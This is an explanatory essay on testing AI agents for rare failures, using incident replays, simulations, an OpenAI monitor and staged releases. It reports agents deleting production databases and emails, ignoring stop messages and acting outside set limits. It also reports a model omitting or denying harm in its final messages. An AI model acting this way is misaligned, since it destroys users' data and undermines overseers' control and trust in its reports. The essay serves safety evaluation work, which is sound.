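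A simulated result can look real and still be wrong. In the Claude Code case from September 2026, the agent deleted a developer's working files because folders in a test copy pointed to them. A simulator without information about those pointers might report a successful cleanup, and the grader would miss the deletion. Running the command in an exact copy of the system would reveal the damage, but only if the developer had saved one. Williams and colleagues used only recordings for which they had the full state of the code.

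They also note that the original run is less useful when the new model takes a very different path. This is a particular problem for emergencies. If the old server agent ignored a failing disk, its log can't show what would have happened if the agent had stopped the cleanup job.

### Routine jobs that ended in deletion

Since random samples contain few crises, developers also need to study past ones. Grigorev (2026), in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, describes using Claude Code to move a website to Amazon's cloud. The agent used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud systems using a file that lists what already exists. Grigorev had combined the website's setup with that of an online course platform to save perhaps $5–10 a month, against the agent's advice.

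The file was on Grigorev's old computer. Without it, Terraform had no record of the existing resources and began to create them all again. Grigorev stopped the process, told the agent to delete only the duplicates, and gave it an archive from the old computer to compare the two sets. The agent replaced the current file with the archived one, which listed the real course platform. It then said it would delete the resources through Terraform because this would be "cleaner and simpler".

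Grigorev thought this sounded logical and didn't intervene. The command deleted the platform's database, which held two and a half years of coursework, along with its automatic backups. Amazon's support staff found another copy and restored it 24 hours later. Grigorev accepted the blame for relying too heavily on the agent and on untested backups.

The critical moment looked like the end of a cleanup job. The command was dangerous because of the agent's mix-up a few steps earlier, so a test that started a fresh agent at the last step would have to recreate that mix-up.

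Another case shows how a small test can mislead. Summer Yue, a director of AI safety research at Meta according to Fortune (2026), asked an agent to suggest which emails to delete but to do nothing until told. In a post reproduced by Willison (2026), Yue says this had worked well on a "toy inbox". The real inbox was so large that the software condensed the agent's history and lost the instruction. The agent began deleting emails and continued after Yue sent messages telling it to stop, so Yue had to run to the computer to end it. Chen produced the same failure experimentally by summarising an agent's history, and a longer test on the toy inbox might have revealed it.

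The PocketOS deletion also began with a routine job. Crane, the company's founder, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent hit a login problem in a test environment and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume, assuming this would affect only that environment. Crane initially had to use a three-month-old backup. Railway, the hosting company, later recovered all the data, according to its employee Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

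*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) compares these two database deletions with a third, at the software company Replit. Instructions did not stop the agent in any case, and the data survived because of copies or recovery systems that the agent couldn't reach. The size of the final loss is therefore a poor measure of how badly an agent behaved.

### Rebuilding incidents as tests

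An incident report usually names a cause, but one case can't show that the cause is correct. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by turning 96 reported incidents into 108 tests. Language models built the tests, and ordinary software determined whether harm had occurred. Nearly every test has a control version designed to be the same except that the suspected hazard is missing.

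One test recreates the incident at Replit, in which a coding agent deleted a live database while changes were forbidden. The reported cause was that development work and the live website shared a database. In the test, running the program's routine checks erases 1,206 records from a simulated live database. In the control, the same checks use a temporary database. The models erased the records in about half of the runs with the shared database and in none of the 15 control runs.

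Across all tests, five models caused harm in 18–33% of runs with the hazard and in at most 1% of runs without it. Every run in the main group contained a hazard, so the 18–33% is a failure rate when a hazard is present, like the 2% in the server example, rather than an overall rate like one failure in 5 million actions.

Wang, Alam and colleagues also examined 164 harmful runs by two of the models. In 64 of them, the agent had read a tool result that revealed the hazard but never named it before acting. The researchers then added a note after each tool result in the tests that the models failed most often. When the note named both the hazard and its consequence, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in only 1 of 40 runs, and the other models did so in at most 62% of runs. With an irrelevant note of the same length, harm rates stayed between 83% and 98%. Many of the agents could avoid the harm once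 told of the danger, which suggests that they had failed to recognise it themselves.

Public reports rarely describe the work that preceded an incident. The median run in these tests lasted 3–12 turns, depending on the model. Twelve of the 108 tests never reproduced the reported harm. Seven of those 12 involved destructive actions or cloud systems, where the reports gave the harmful command but little of what led up to it.

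The researchers also rebuilt Grigorev's accident. GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused no harm in a total of 12 runs, half of them in the coding products that people use. Either these models handle the situation better or the test lacks something that made the original mistake likely. Even if the runs were independent, 12 successes would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 22%.

An agent's own explanation doesn't fill this gap. Crane's agent wrote a detailed confession, but only when asked to explain a disaster that was already known. In 77 of 136 harmful runs of the rebuilt incidents, Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in its final message.

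### The model OpenAI paused

A company that deploys its own agents can keep the full trajectories that public reports leave out. In July 2026, OpenAI described how it had used failures from the internal release of a model it had designed to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they reached a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes acted outside the limits OpenAI had set. In one case, it posted its results publicly despite instructions to post them only to Slack. In another, individual steps looked acceptable but together led to an outcome nobody would have approved.

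After pausing access, OpenAI turned the failures into new tests. It found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, and trained the model to remember them better. It also added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory and can pause the agent. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the original situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged the missed actions low in severity and restored limited access. Several weeks later, it reported no serious evasion of the safeguards.

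OpenAI says that doing better on the new tests led to safer behaviour in use, but it gives no figures. The replays were also an easy test in one respect, because OpenAI had designed the safeguards with those failures in mind. And a few weeks without a serious incident can't rule out rare failures.

One action that OpenAI classed as low-severity was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop. The command did no damage because it timed out. A test that records only the outcome would count this near miss as harmless.

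### Failures that nobody has recorded

Tests built from incidents cover only what has already happened. A rough estimate of how much they miss comes from a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet seen. The chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is approximately:

number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ total number of incidents

Wang, Alam and colleagues sorted 199 incidents into 38 classes, according to where the agent worked and what went wrong. Fourteen classes contained a single incident, so the Good–Turing formula puts the chance that the next incident belongs to a new class at 14 ÷ 199, or about 7%. The true chance is probably higher, because the formula relies on future incidents coming from the same mix as past ones. Incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026, so the mix is changing quickly.

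These classes are also broad, so a new incident can belong to a familiar class and still get past the existing tests. When Crane reported the deletion at PocketOS, Railway's chief executive replied that it should not have been possible and added, "We have evals for this." Abdelwahab explains that customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but an older route for automated requests deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to that route. Similarly, a server agent could pass every test based on one company's disk failure and still delete the last copy through a different backup program.

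Incident catalogues can't provide failure rates either. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) collected 487 public events in *The Agent Incident Registry* and warn that nobody knows how many agent runs these came from. Some organisations publish more than others, and people seldom report safeguards that worked. Of the records where an agent built on generative AI acted, 24% involved real harm, but this rose to 40% when the researchers removed the ten largest sources.

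A catalogue is more useful for finding gaps in existing tests. Kumar and colleagues list 92 failures that involved no attacker, 87 of which caused real harm. They compared their records with InjecAgent and found that all 1,054 of its test cases involve an attacker, so an agent could pass every one and still delete the wrong database during routine work.

Tests drawn from old incidents can also become too easy. In 23 of the 108 tests, the five main models caused no harm but older or weaker ones did. A developer should keep these tests to detect whether old problems return, but a perfect score on them is little evidence that a model is free of new problems.

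### Releasing an agent in stages

A staged release starts with a few users and expands if the results are good. It can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for, while limiting how many people they affect. OpenAI argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so a company also needs to monitor early use and be able to pause or withdraw a model.

*Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank combines simulation with staged release. Simulated customers talk to candidate support agents, while software invents the results of tool calls. Only versions that do well go on to a trial with real customers. The researchers used more than 16,000 simulated conversations to choose a new model. In the live trial, the chosen model raised the share of sessions that customers completed without asking for a person by 8.8 percentage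 points.

Scores in the simulation closely matched real scores across four earlier versions of an agent, although four is a small sample for establishing a correlation. Alcobaça and colleagues also measured common outcomes, such as unnecessary transfers to a human. A short trial provides plenty of evidence about these outcomes but much less about rare emergencies.

Suppose a company first gives a new server agent to 20 customers for 50 days. The 20 agents will take 2 million actions, enough to measure the false-alarm rate well, but will meet only about 20 emergencies. The table compares an agent that mishandles 2% of emergencies with one that mishandles 20%.

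| Emergencies mishandled | Expected failures among 20 | Chance of no failures | Chance of at least two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4 | 67% | 6% |
| 20% | 4 | 1% | 93% |

If the company pauses the release after a second failure, it will almost always catch the much worse agent and rarely interrupt the better one. In a full release to 1,000 customers over the same period, the worse agent would have failed about 200 times. But 20 emergencies are too few to distinguish a 2% failure rate from 1%, and the rule works only if somebody notices each failure. An agent that overlooks empty backups could finish all 50 days with an apparently perfect record, so the company would have to check the backups itself.
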